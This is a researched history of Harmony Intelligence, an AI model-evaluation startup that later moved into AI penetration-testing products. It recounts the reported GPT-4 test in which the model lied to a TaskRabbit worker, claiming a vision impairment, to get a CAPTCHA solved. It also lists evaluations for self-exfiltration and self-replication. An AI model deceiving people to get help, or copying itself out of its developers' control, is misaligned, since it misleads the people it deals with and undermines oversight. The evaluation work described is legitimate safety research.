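# The founding and early history of Harmony Intelligence

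## The founders and why they started the company

Harmony Intelligence is a small technology company that began by testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and later moved into AI products for cyber defence. Its founders are Soroush Pour, the chief executive, and Alex Browne, the chief technology officer. The company describes itself as a remote-first startup with staff in San Francisco and Sydney, and says its mission is the safe flourishing of humanity alongside ever more advanced AI. One directory page, Startup Intros' *Harmony Intelligence*, lists George Munguia as a third founder, but the company names only Pour and Browne. Startup Intros elsewhere lists Munguia as running an unrelated Tennessee firm called Harmony, so the listing probably mixes up the two companies.

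Harmony's first business was third-party evaluation, which means testing AI models built by other organisations. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. The models tested are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Evaluators also do red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the weakness. In *Third-Party Evals*, a short talk about the company's first year, Pour (2024) said the company focused exclusively on catastrophic risk, the risk of society-wide harm from, for example, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

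A lab might want an outsider to test its models because its own staff have a stake in the launch, so a good result carries more weight when it comes from someone who doesn't. Some tests also need specialist skills that a lab may prefer to hire from outside. Governments have to judge models they did not build, often with few engineers of their own. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that this arrangement reverses the burden of proof, since development continues by default until somebody outside shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay also points out that the UK's AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, concedes that its tests fall short of a full safety assessment.

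### Duke, Fireplace Labs and Plaid

Most public information about the two founders comes from the founders themselves, through company announcements, interviews and career profiles. They met at Duke University in North Carolina. Pour earned a degree in mechanical engineering, according to The Org's *Soroush J. Pour*, and Browne finished a dual degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 2014, according to The Org's *Alex Browne*.

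Between their time at Duke and at the financial technology firm Plaid, Pour and Browne co-founded Fireplace Labs, a software shop in the Raleigh-Durham area. Harmony Intelligence's March 2025 seed funding announcement omits this company. Stackforce's *Soroush J. Pour*, a copy of Pour's own career profile, dates the firm from December 2013 to March 2015 and mentions a third founder. Its projects included a bot for a New York hedge fund that collected orders from several Bitcoin exchanges and traded on the price differences, and a Facebook referral app for a wedding startup. Harmony is therefore at least the second company that Pour and Browne have started together. Pour had also run an earlier startup, WealthLift, an investment-education site that he co-founded in 2011, built up to more than 70,000 users and sold.

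Plaid makes software that lets other companies' apps connect to their customers' bank accounts. According to the announcement, both founders were among Plaid's first 20 employees. This fits Pour's profile, which has him joining in April 2015 and Plaid growing from 15 people to 170 while he was there. He and three other engineers rebuilt Plaid's interface for outside developers. He became an engineering manager in March 2017, and over the next year and a half he managed three teams, responsible for security, production infrastructure and the connections to banks.

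The security team was Plaid's first. Pour hired two senior engineers for it and managed a group of outside consultants, so he had been a client of external security specialists before he became one. The company's announcement mentions attempted network breaches and "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords stolen from one site on another. The announcement doesn't give a role for Browne at Plaid, and The Org's summary of his career doesn't mention Plaid.

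This job is more clearly connected to Harmony than the other earlier ones, because cyberattack was one of the two abilities the new company's testing focused on. The infrastructure work probably mattered too. Pour told his 2024 audience that much of the work in evals is basic software engineering, such as starting virtual machines and clearing out whatever the last test left behind. He credited the company's engineering background with a good part of its early success.

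### Pour's detour through food

Pour left Plaid in August 2018. In a 2020 interview for *Spotlight On*, a series by the Australian venture capital firm Blackbird, he said that about three months after leaving, a friend at the Good Food Institute, which promotes replacements for animal farming, made him aware of the problems of the food system. An unsigned essay in Vow's *Our People*, which may well be his, makes the exit sound less straightforward. Its writer burned out at the end of 2017, after a first year as an engineering manager at Plaid, and went home to Sydney for four weeks to rest and think.

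Pour then spent about 18 months travelling and studying. According to his profile, he worked on three New Zealand farms, interviewed supermarket shoppers about plant-based food, and spent a week with grain growers around Moree in New South Wales to ask whether they would plant protein crops. He also did some security work during this time, spending three months in 2019 building a system to store passwords and keys for a company named Trellis.

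In February 2020 he joined Vow, a Sydney startup that grows meat from animal cells, as its first engineer. His job was to build tools for the scientists. In *New Developments*, an interview for the software company Retool, he told Justin G. that these were microscope imaging, robots that move liquids between containers, and data systems for tracking samples. He also complained that laboratory science was badly under-automated and that nobody had written a playbook for fixing it. He told Blackbird that automation let one scientist do the work of 80, though he seems to have meant particular procedures, and the interview doesn't explain how Vow measured this.

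Vow made Pour Head of Technology in January 2022. His team covered all research and development and included scientists, engineers and manufacturing staff. Harmony's announcement describes it as a 35-person team. According to Stackforce's copy of the profile, the team had about 35 people at its largest, and Pour held the post for nine months.

Vow is less closely linked to Harmony than Plaid is. He isn't known to have learned anything about AI models from working on cultured meat. But he did gain experience that an evaluation company needs, in hiring and running a team of researchers and engineers and in automating slow manual experiments.

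### Browne's route through blockchain and machine learning

Browne's career was more technical. The Org lists him as lead engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, engineer in residence at the blockchain company 0x, and then technical lead and machine learning engineer at Edge Analytics, which builds software for clients. Harmony's announcement calls him a technical lead at both 0x Labs and Edge Analytics, and says he worked on security-critical blockchain systems and machine learning systems for customers including Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects.

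Working on blockchain software is demanding training in security, since an attacker who finds a bug can often take the money directly and nobody can reverse the transfer. Browne's job at Edge Analytics may have mattered more. In January 2023 Browne was a guest on Pour's podcast, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*. According to Pour's notes for the episode, Browne had spent the previous three years on AI engineering at Edge Analytics, and had worked closely with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for practical uses including Google products. Browne had therefore worked with large language models well before most software engineers did, and Pour had no comparable experience at that point.

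### Pour's reasons

Pour explained his motives most fully in a 2025 newspaper interview, republished as Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*. He said he had followed AI since about 2014, but six or seven years before the interview he had thought he could have the biggest impact by working on climate change and sustainability, so he went into cultured meat. He still considered climate a big problem, but AI then reached what he called an inflection point, when one could see how quickly it would take over much of the economy. He said AI was "coming really fast and we're really not ready for it", which was why he started working on the problem and eventually founded Harmony. He had made a similar case to an Australian Senate committee in 2024.

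Pour gave that account while promoting a funding round, but older material supports the part about food. His profile dates his decision to work on food to November 2018, which fits "six or seven years" before 2025. The reasons he lists there are somewhat broader than climate and include human health, food security, the environment and animal welfare. His own account is the only evidence that he was following AI in 2014. If he was, it had little effect on his career for most of the next decade, apart from a December 2019 investment in Ripe Robotics, a company that uses computer vision to pick fruit and whose board he later joined.

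His profile also lists a sabbatical on AI safety from January to July 2023. He writes there that highly capable AI, eventually reaching full autonomy, will be "the defining trend of the 21st Century", so he wanted to understand the field and move into it full-time. At first he seems to have kept open the option of returning to his job. An undated episode of the Engineered for Impact podcast, *Transitioning to a higher impact career with Soroush Pour*, introduces him as on sabbatical from his role as head of Special Projects at Vow. According to its timestamps, about eleven minutes of the episode are about engineers in alternative protein and five and a half are about AI safety.

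### The AGI Show

Pour's podcast is the best evidence of what the founders thought before they had a company to promote. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Pour defines as AI that matches human-level capabilities. The introductory episode came out on 13 November 2022, 17 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Pour was publicly interested in AGI before ChatGPT set off a rush of interest.

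In the first run of episodes, Pour asked each guest when AGI would arrive. Logan Riggs Smith, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was interviewed in November 2022. Browne followed on 10 January 2023, then the technical head of a chip company, and then Ryan Kupyn, an Amazon forecaster who had beaten more than 500 others in a 2022 prediction contest.

On 22 May 2023 Browne was back. He had contacted Pour himself, because developments in the four months since his first appearance had brought his forecast for AGI closer. Pour's reading list for the episode gives a fair idea of what the two had been looking at, most of it to do with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March:

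- GPT-4 passed the bar exam with a score in the top 10%, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%.
- On a set of programming problems it solved 31 of the 41 easy ones, against 12 for GPT-3.5. On the hard ones it managed only 3 of 45, against none.
- It could use tools such as a calculator with very little instruction.
- Its accuracy went up on a range of tasks when users simply asked it to check its own answers.

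The list also includes a test that looks a lot like Harmony's later business, because an outside organisation was probing someone else's frontier model for a worrying ability. In an exercise run by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. Pour was pointing listeners to this test about two months before the date he gives for the start of Harmony.

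In episode 6, recorded in June 2023, Pour and his co-host Hunter Jay, the head of Ripe Robotics, pulled together what they had heard and made their own forecasts for AGI, superintelligence and an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway improvement in AI. They disagreed about when AGI would probably arrive. Their figures are in a linked spreadsheet. The episode notes don't give the years that they or Browne predicted, only the direction in which Browne's forecast had shifted.

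Around this time Pour also advertised the show on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post. Writing as Soroush, he said he worked full-time on AGI alignment and described the podcast as part of that work. He wanted to reach newcomers to the field with roughly a technical undergraduate education. The post mentions episode 4, so he wrote it after 31 March 2023, most likely during the sabbatical. He was still fairly new to the field. In the notes to a later episode he recommends an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, as "crucial to my understanding of the field", and the sabbatical included ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety research.

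As announced in the LessWrong post, the next episodes turned from when AGI might come to how people should respond. From August 2023 to June 2024, Pour interviewed people who ran safety courses, research groups and training programmes. In October 2023 Adam Gleave, head of the safety research organisation FAR AI, suggested that someone should produce a kind of consumer report on the safety of AI models. Pour had already begun work on Harmony by then.

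Sources disagree about when Pour started the company. His profile lists him at Harmony from July 2023, the month the sabbatical ended. The Org lists Browne as co-founder and technology chief from December 2023. Airtree, the venture capital firm that led the 2025 funding round, gives the founding year as 2024 on its page *Harmony Intelligence*. In October 2024, Pour said the company was one year old and that its work in that first year included a paper on automated red-teaming, presumably the one his podcast notes date to 2023. Most likely, Pour started in the middle of 2023 and Browne joined him at the end of the year. Airtree's date may refer to a later formal step, or it may be wrong.

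## The first year as an outside evaluator of AI models

Harmony was operating by November 2023, when it published its first paper, on automated red-teaming. Built In, a jobs directory, gives 2024 as the founding year, which is therefore probably too late, as is the year Airtree gives.

In his talk of 24 October 2024, Pour described Harmony as a public benefit company, a for-profit form in which the mission ranks equally with shareholder returns. In the several American states that offer a version of this form, directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' financial interests, and generally only shareholders can sue them for failing to. The details vary by state, and Pour didn't mention where Harmony had registered. The form matters more for an evaluator than for most startups, because a lab that pays for a test may well prefer a result that shows no problems. Directors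 of a public benefit company have some legal protection if they lose a client by reporting a bad result, but the form can't force them to report it.

The company was small. Pour described it in the talk as four research engineers "and growing quickly", but didn't make clear whether that included the two founders. Built In lists five employees. According to Harmony Intelligence's careers page, which dates from after the move into cyber defence, staff can live anywhere but should generally be available from 10pm to 3am UTC. This covers the morning in Sydney and the afternoon in San Francisco, the company's two cities. Staff also meet at off-sites, including one in Kyoto and one in Fiji.

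An early recruitment post, *Harmony Intelligence is Hiring!*, gives the dangers that the company set out to measure. It mentions only one published paper, and the second came out in August 2024, so the post probably dates from the first half of that year. The job was Founding Research Engineer, and whoever took it would look for dangerous abilities in these areas, among others:

- cybersecurity
- biosecurity
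- persuasion and manipulation
- self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) and self-replication (a model making further copies of itself)

This was a lot for a handful of people to cover, and the work they actually got was narrower.

### The first projects

By October 2024 Harmony had done evaluation projects with two "top AI labs", one major government and one research funder. Pour named none of them in the talk. A typical project tested one frontier model for one catastrophic risk. Most of the work was on cybersecurity and on model autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, including copying itself or acquiring resources. He said the company was also interested in other areas, so biosecurity and persuasion seem to have been mostly ambitions then. That isn't surprising, since a good biology test needs biologists, while a few software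 engineers can build a cyber test on ordinary computers.

The size of the lab projects is unclear. The careers page says Harmony "contributed to" the safety evaluations of frontier models from leading labs, which could mean designing a whole test or supplying one part of somebody else's.

Harmony's work for governments is a little easier to check. In its March 2025 funding announcement, the company said it had supported the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with cybersecurity testing of frontier models. The network brings together government bodies that test advanced AI, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

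Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), names Harmony as one of five organisations whose researchers it drew on for a joint exercise by the network to test AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out their plans. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's institute led the other half, on cybersecurity. The findings came out in July 2025, four months after Harmony's announcement, so the company was presumably referring to work still in progress. The department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the same five organisations for an earlier exercise, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

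This supports Harmony's claim only weakly. An earlier news item from the department about the agent exercise credits the other four organisations but not Harmony, and the page that does name Harmony was updated in June 2026. The network's report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists about 70 contributors without their employers. Neither Pour nor Browne is among them, though other Harmony staff could be. Harmony probably took part, since the department has no obvious reason to credit a company that didn't, but how much it did is unclear.

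### How Pour thinks an evaluation should work

Pour gave his audience some advice on designing evaluations, which he said sounded obvious but was "exceedingly rare" in practice.

Pour wanted a test to measure something people care about. In his view, a model can trigger many existing evals without changing anyone's mind about the risk. A model that passes a quiz on hacking terms probably won't delay a launch, but one that breaks into a realistic copy of a well-defended company network without help might. His example of a result worth looking for was a massive change in the cybersecurity landscape. But a test this demanding may show nothing until the danger is close, so a lab would probably also want easier tests that give earlier warning.

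The test also has to measure what its designers claim it does, which psychologists call construct validity. Pour said Harmony spent a lot of time on this with its partners. The network's agent exercise shows how easily a test can fall short of this. In some of its tasks, the user made a harmless request but left out something important, such as which of several people with the same name the agent should send information to. An agent that did something harmful failed the task, but under the scoring rules that Seah and colleagues describe, it could also fail by refusing outright or being unable to use the tools. A low score on these tasks could therefore mean that the agent was dangerous, or just that it was overcautious or bad at using the tools.

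Pour's main example of good practice was the human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test. Here is a case with invented numbers. A model breaks into 12 out of 20 practice networks, with four hours for each. That is 60%, which sounds alarming. Now give computer science students the same networks, the same four hours and ordinary internet access:

- If the students get into 11 networks, the model is only one ahead. With 20 networks that could easily be luck, and the model hasn't given attackers much that they couldn't already get by recruiting a student.
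- If the students get into 2 networks and professional security testers get into 12, the model is ten ahead of the students and level with the professionals. Anyone with access to the model would then have something close to professional skill available.

The model scores 60% in both cases. Pour wanted to know the difference from the baseline, because a high score alone doesn't show that anything has changed in the world. If the worry is misuse, a further step is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. All of this costs money, because somebody has to recruit and pay the participants.

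Evaluators reset the test machines before each run for a similar reason, and Pour thought they should take basic engineering jobs like this seriously. Suppose a model cracks a password on its first attempt and creates a new account for itself. If the second attempt starts on the same machine, the model may find that account and get in without cracking anything. Its success rate goes up although it hasn't become better at hacking. Changes left over from an earlier attempt can also lower the score, for example if the first attempt crashed a program that the second one needs. Evaluators therefore run these tests on virtual machines, simulated computers that they can delete and replace with a clean copy. Government testers have had problems with these machines too, and the report by Seah and colleagues has an appendix on bugs in the ones used for its cybersecurity tests.

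Pour also thought too many people who cared about evals wrote about their importance when they could have been writing evals and talking to the people who would use them. He advised finding out what labs and governments could manage and accepting gradual progress, because an evaluator who insists on the "gold-plated version" may end up doing nothing. This is sensible, but it can conflict with his other advice. A client with little time or money may well want to drop the human baseline first because it is slow and expensive, but the result is much harder to interpret without it.

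### The AI Risk Repository

An evaluator also has to decide which risks to test for. Harmony's second paper addresses this problem by presenting the AI Risk Repository, a free public database released in August 2024 by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several partners. In an announcement by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, Pour argued that evaluators needed a list like this to catch risks systematically, and that without one they were more likely to miss a risk because they didn't know about it.

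The repository is a collection of other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it in several steps:

1. They searched a large database of academic papers and seven collections of preprints for documents that set out a general classification of AI risks. Including later steps, they retrieved more than 17,000 records.
2. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, with software that learned from their decisions which records were likely to be relevant.
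3. The team followed citations forwards and backwards from the documents they had chosen, and asked the authors and other experts what was missing. This left them with 43 documents.
4. From these they extracted 777 risks, keeping the original wording and page numbers.
5. To sort the risks, they took an existing classification, tried to fit the risks into it and changed the categories when something didn't fit. They repeated this until the categories worked.

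The team sorted the risks in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The second is by type of harm, with seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 23 subdomains.

The existing lists were incomplete. On average, a document covered about a third of the 23 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 16. Of the subdomains closest to Harmony's work, the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 54% of the documents, but the one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities appeared in only 20%. Someone relying on a single published list could easily have missed the category that Harmony was set up to test.

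The database has more than doubled since then. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team released new versions in December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025. The database now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents and has a 24th subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

Pour and his colleague James Dao, two of the paper's ten authors, had a supporting role. A later version credits them with supervision and, like all the authors, with reviewing and editing the text, while others did the searching, extraction and analysis. It also lists their jobs at Harmony as a potential conflict of interest and states that this did not affect the design or conclusions. By Harmony's count, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the company's two papers nine times.

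The repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is, which Slattery and colleagues list as a limitation. A company with four engineers can use it to check whether it has overlooked a risk, but still has to decide which few of the 1,700 risks are worth months of work.

### Evidence to the Australian Senate

Pour testified to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Canberra on 16 August 2024, about ten weeks before the talk. The Senate had set up the committee in March to examine the opportunities and risks of AI for Australia. Pour appeared with Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors, a charity that works on policy for large-scale risks. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists separate opening statements from the two organisations.

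Pour mainly asked for a national AI safety institute, like those the UK and the US already had. Australia had committed to something similar at a summit in Seoul that May, but had not yet acted. In *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release about the hearing from Australians for AI Safety, Pour warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety". He also argued that Australian researchers and businesses had world-leading skills but too little government support, and that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry".

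Harmony stood to gain from this because it was an Australian company selling that kind of testing. But people with less at stake also supported the idea. More than 40 Australian AI experts had asked for an institute in a joint submission, and a Microsoft executive spoke in favour of one at the inquiry.

Within two weeks of the hearing, Good Ancestors and Harmony jointly sent written answers to further questions from the senators. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* include five sets of these answers. One, for Senator David Pocock, was about how to fund and structure the institute. The others covered deepfakes, workers' participation, how to engage the government on AI safety, and how the Canadian and EU AI acts would apply in Australia.

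In November 2024 the committee called for economy-wide laws on high-risk uses of AI (Muscat, 2024). In his additional comments, Senator David Pocock (2024) quoted Sadler's evidence and recommended funding a national AI safety centre. The Australian Government (2026) has since provided A$29.8 million over four years to establish an Australian AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier models and advise ministers but will not be a regulator.

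### Mandatory tests and weak science

Pour wanted governments to do more than set up institutes. In the October talk he called it "a big issue" that evals were still voluntary, and said that evals and audits should be mandatory "on some level". He reasoned that a lab that doesn't have to test its models has less reason to put staff and time into testing them. Mandatory evals would also bring more business to companies like Harmony.

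In the same talk he admitted that the science of evals was "still really weak". For example, he said, evaluators had no principled way to decide which risks to measure, and they couldn't say with much confidence how well they had covered the risks they chose.

These two positions are awkward to hold together. If nobody knows how much a set of tests has missed, a law requiring them could give the public false confidence in any model that passes. But waiting for better science could take years, and labs would have little outside pressure to help produce it. A law could instead require labs to give outside testers access and publish the results, without setting a pass mark that the science can't yet support. Pour didn't go into this detail in the talk, though he did ask for more research on the science of evals.

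## Seed funding and the turn to cyber defence

In March 2025 Harmony Intelligence announced that it had raised US$3 million (A$4.75 million) in a seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable outside investment. Airtree led the round, and more than 30 other investors joined, including Eric Ries, author of *The Lean Startup*, and the funds First Row Partners and Maxwell Capital. FinTech Global's *AI cybersecurity startup Harmony Intelligence secures $3m seed round* also lists the chief executive of Adept AI, a former chief technology officer of Plaid, and the head of global AI policy at the design software company Canva as investors. There is no known record of Harmony taking part in the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

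The newspaper article that Stockhead republished valued Harmony at more than $10 million. These are probably Australian dollars, since the article marks US dollars separately, which makes the figure about US$6.3 million. At a valuation of exactly A$10 million including the new money, the investors would have bought almost half the company. Seed investors usually take much less, so either the valuation was well above A$10 million or the figure leaves out the new money.

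The founders planned to spend the money on growth in Australia and the US, including hiring more software engineers and security experts, according to Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round* (2025). Harmony Intelligence also advertised for a chief of staff on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand. The undated advertisement, *Chief of Staff*, offers stock options for 0.1% to 1% of the company and asks for "genuine passion for our mission". Many people in AI safety come from the effective altruism movement, so Harmony was still recruiting from the AI safety community for at least some jobs.

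### The planned product

Harmony was building software for penetration testing, an authorised attack on a computer system, made to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Companies often hire human specialists to do this for a week or two, perhaps once a year. Harmony wanted an AI system to do it all the time:

1. The customer gives permission and agrees which systems to test.
2. The software probes those systems for a way in, as a hired hacker would.
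3. When it finds a weakness, it reports it.
4. The customer's engineers repair the weakness.
5. The software keeps probing, in case a later change opens a new hole.

An online shop might, for example, end the web address of each order with the order number. If a programmer rewrites the order page and forgets to include the check that an order belongs to the person asking for it, any customer can change 1001 to 1002 in the address and read a stranger's details. If the shop has its yearly security test in March and the mistake happens in April, the hole could stay open for 11 months. Software that tests continuously could try neighbouring order numbers on the day of the mistake. Pour told the newspaper that such a hole would be found "within minutes", though he also said that a lot of research and development remained.

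Penetration testing is a different business from evaluating models, even though an AI system tries to break into something in both. An evaluator builds a temporary practice network to learn about the model, while a penetration-testing customer uses the model to learn about its own systems. Harmony's evaluation clients had been labs, a government and a research funder, whereas almost any business with a website could buy a penetration test. The test results go to that business's engineers, who have good reason to keep them private until they have fixed the problems. An evaluation result may matter to many more people than the client, because it can influence whether a lab releases a model to millions of people.

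The tester's incentives are probably better in the new business. A customer who pays to have vulnerabilities found generally wants to hear about them, which isn't always true of a lab about to launch a model. But some companies buy a security test only because their clients or auditors demand one, and they would be happy with a report that listed no problems.

Much of the technical skill carries over. In the cybersecurity half of the government network's agent exercise, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of practice hacking tasks. Seah and colleagues describe a standard setup that allowed ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The testers then varied the tools, instructions and limits. Network members also read transcripts to see how the models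 behaved.

Anyone building an AI penetration tester faces the same choices. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes in the exercise, so a company that pays for every token may gain little from letting an agent run longer. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In a commercial product, a fault like this could lead a customer to believe that a system was secure when the attacking software had broken.

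Other parts of the job are new. Practice hacking tasks usually have a known answer, such as hidden text that proves the model got in, but on a customer's system somebody has to work out whether a suspected vulnerability is real and whether it matters to the business. An agent can also do real damage there, because nobody can wipe a live system and start again after each attempt.

### The founders' argument for AI defences

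Browne argued in the announcement that attackers using AI would exploit weaknesses faster than human teams could patch them. He concluded that "only AI-powered defenses can move faster than AI-powered attacks". Pour said Harmony was working most closely on the threat from AI systems as good as the world's best human attackers. Such systems could run continuously and do in minutes what takes a human researcher hours, days or weeks.

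This is plausible, but the planned product would address only part of the problem. Browne worried about the speed of patching, and Harmony's software would find vulnerabilities but leave people to patch them. If a company already has 200 known vulnerabilities and time to fix ten a month, finding another 50 faster doesn't help much, unless the software also shows which ones an attacker could use. The product would help most where companies don't know about their vulnerabilities.

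The examples in the announcement don't fit the product very well either. Most are about deepfakes, including a fraud in which criminals impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup and tricked an employee into paying them US$25 million. A penetration test of Arup's web applications would probably not have stopped them.

Two outsiders with a financial interest in the company supported the founders' case in the press. Jax Vullinghs, a partner at Airtree, one of the investors, spoke of an "arms race" in AI security. Zach Brock, the chief executive of Adept AI and also an investor, praised the penetration-testing platform as a way to narrow the gap between attack and defence.

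Pour presented cybersecurity as only part of Harmony's purpose. He said the world would need "a lot of new tools and institutions" to keep up with faster changes in risks, the economy and geopolitics. He described cybersecurity as the first part of that problem but didn't say what the second would be.

### How the company's description of itself changed

Harmony's own descriptions show the change happening in steps:

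- **First half of 2024 (probably):** *Harmony Intelligence is Hiring!* describes a company "specifically focused on reducing catastrophic AI risk" through evals, red-teaming and audits.
- **October 2024:** Pour told his audience that Harmony was "focused exclusively" on this work.
- **March 2025:** The funding announcement describes a builder of "defensive AI products" that also tests AI systems for labs, businesses and governments.
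- **2025 or later:** On its careers page, Harmony Intelligence gives its "present focus" as preventing AI risks related to cybersecurity.
- **August 2025:** The company's home page offers "AI-Powered Security Review for Web Apps & APIs", according to a copy in Gridinsoft's *Harmonyintelligence.com Suspicious Website* (2025). APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data.
- **Early 2026:** Pour's profile, as copied by Stackforce, offers security audits and doesn't mention evaluating models.

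Gridinsoft's title comes from an automated scan that marked the site down partly for having few visitors, and it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The scan also includes the registration record for Harmony's web address, dated 12 July 2023. This supports Pour's date for the company's founding over the 2024 date in some directories.

Harmony announced the funding less than five months after the talk that included the word "exclusively". Raising money from more than 30 investors takes time, so the founders were probably preparing the change soon after the talk, if not before it. An older description on Airtree's job board calls catastrophic-risk evaluations and red-teaming Harmony's "initial focus", so the company had allowed for a later change.

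None of these descriptions explains why Harmony changed direction, but one likely reason is the size of the market. Only a few labs build frontier models, and in 2024 Pour complained that they weren't required to test them. Many thousands of companies run web applications, and plenty already pay for security tests. Venture investors generally want a market of that size. The move was also easier because Pour had run a security team at Plaid and most of Harmony's evaluation work was already on cybersecurity and model autonomy.

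The mission statement hardly changed. On Built In, the line about security reviews for web apps appears directly above the old promise of the "safe flourishing of humanity", which now comes with an invitation to help build the defences humanity will need. Stopping criminals from breaking into businesses fits that mission but is a much narrower aim than finding out whether a new model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

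### Whether model evaluation continued

Harmony continued its evaluation work for a time after it raised the seed funding. The Australian government credited Harmony's researchers in the agent exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, though some of that work may have been finished before the funding announcement.

The timing of Harmony's earlier government work is also unclear. Its claim in March to have supported the network's cybersecurity testing could refer to the agent exercise, which was then unpublished. It could also refer to the network's February 2025 exercise, which was already complete. Harmony contributed to that exercise too, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), a study of how countries share evaluation work, describes it as covering cybersecurity as well as languages.

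After July 2025, the public evidence shows Harmony advising and reviewing, but not testing models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) lists the company among the Australian contributors to a November 2025 supplement to the International AI Safety Report. The department's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*, the next full edition, lists it again. Neither page describes what Harmony contributed. People at the company were evidently still following AI safety closely enough to take part, but their participation doesn't show that anyone was paying them to test models.

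The lack of later testing records is only weak evidence that the work stopped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (November 2026) found no published joint exercise by the network after July 2025, so there was no later one that could have named Harmony. Harmony's work for labs was confidential from the start and could have continued without any public record. Still, a company seeking more evaluation clients would probably mention evaluations when describing its services, and by early 2026 Pour's profile no longer did. Model evaluation had most likely become a sideline by then, if it continued at all.

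### Where the company stands in late 2026

Pour expected to release the product within six months of March 2025. By 13 August, Harmony was advertising an "AI AppSec Agent" (AppSec is short for application security) on its home page, which used a large language model to find serious weaknesses in web applications and APIs. The company had therefore at least begun to sell a product roughly on schedule.

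It probably differed somewhat from the product Pour had described. His profile from early 2026 advertises "white-box" audits, in which the tester can read the customer's source code instead of only attacking from outside. CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, describes a service that Harmony's staff run for the customer. The AI agent reviews the code and infrastructure, taking into account what the business does. Harmony's security experts then check its findings, and the customer receives them in order of importance. Pour's profile presents having Harmony run the service as an advantage, since customers have "no new tool to learn". Neither description mentions the continuous probing that was central to the plan in March 2025.

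Having people check the results saves customers from investigating false alarms. Suppose an agent reports 50 possible weaknesses in a customer's code, 45 of them false alarms, and each report takes half a day to investigate. The customer's engineers would spend 25 working days to find five real problems, and many would give up well before the end. If Harmony does the checking, the customer sees only the five real problems. But Harmony's staff then have to spend those 25 days, so the company can't take on many more customers without hiring more experts or making the agent more accurate.

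Harmony's team was small. The newspaper's team photograph from March 2025 shows five people: Pour, Browne, James Dao, Chris Mathwin and Collin Gray. This matches Built In's count, and other directories give a range of one to ten. Harmony may have hired security staff after the round, because CyberSecTools mentions staff with experience at the financial technology firms Moneytree and StashAway, and neither firm appears in the careers page's summary of the team. Pour seems to have moved from Sydney, where the newspaper said he was based, to San Francisco, the location given in his 2026 profile.

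How well the audits sell is unclear. In March 2025 Pour said Harmony was working with some early customers at the "design partner" stage, when customers try an unfinished product and help shape it. He didn't name them, and the later descriptions give no customer names or revenue.

The investment databases Preqin and Fundable list the March 2025 round as Harmony's only one, and there are no known reports of later funding, a sale or a closure. The most recent dated description of the business is Pour's profile from early 2026, when he was still chief executive. Harmony is probably still a small private company selling security audits in late 2026, but a firm of this size could raise more money or wind down without press coverage.
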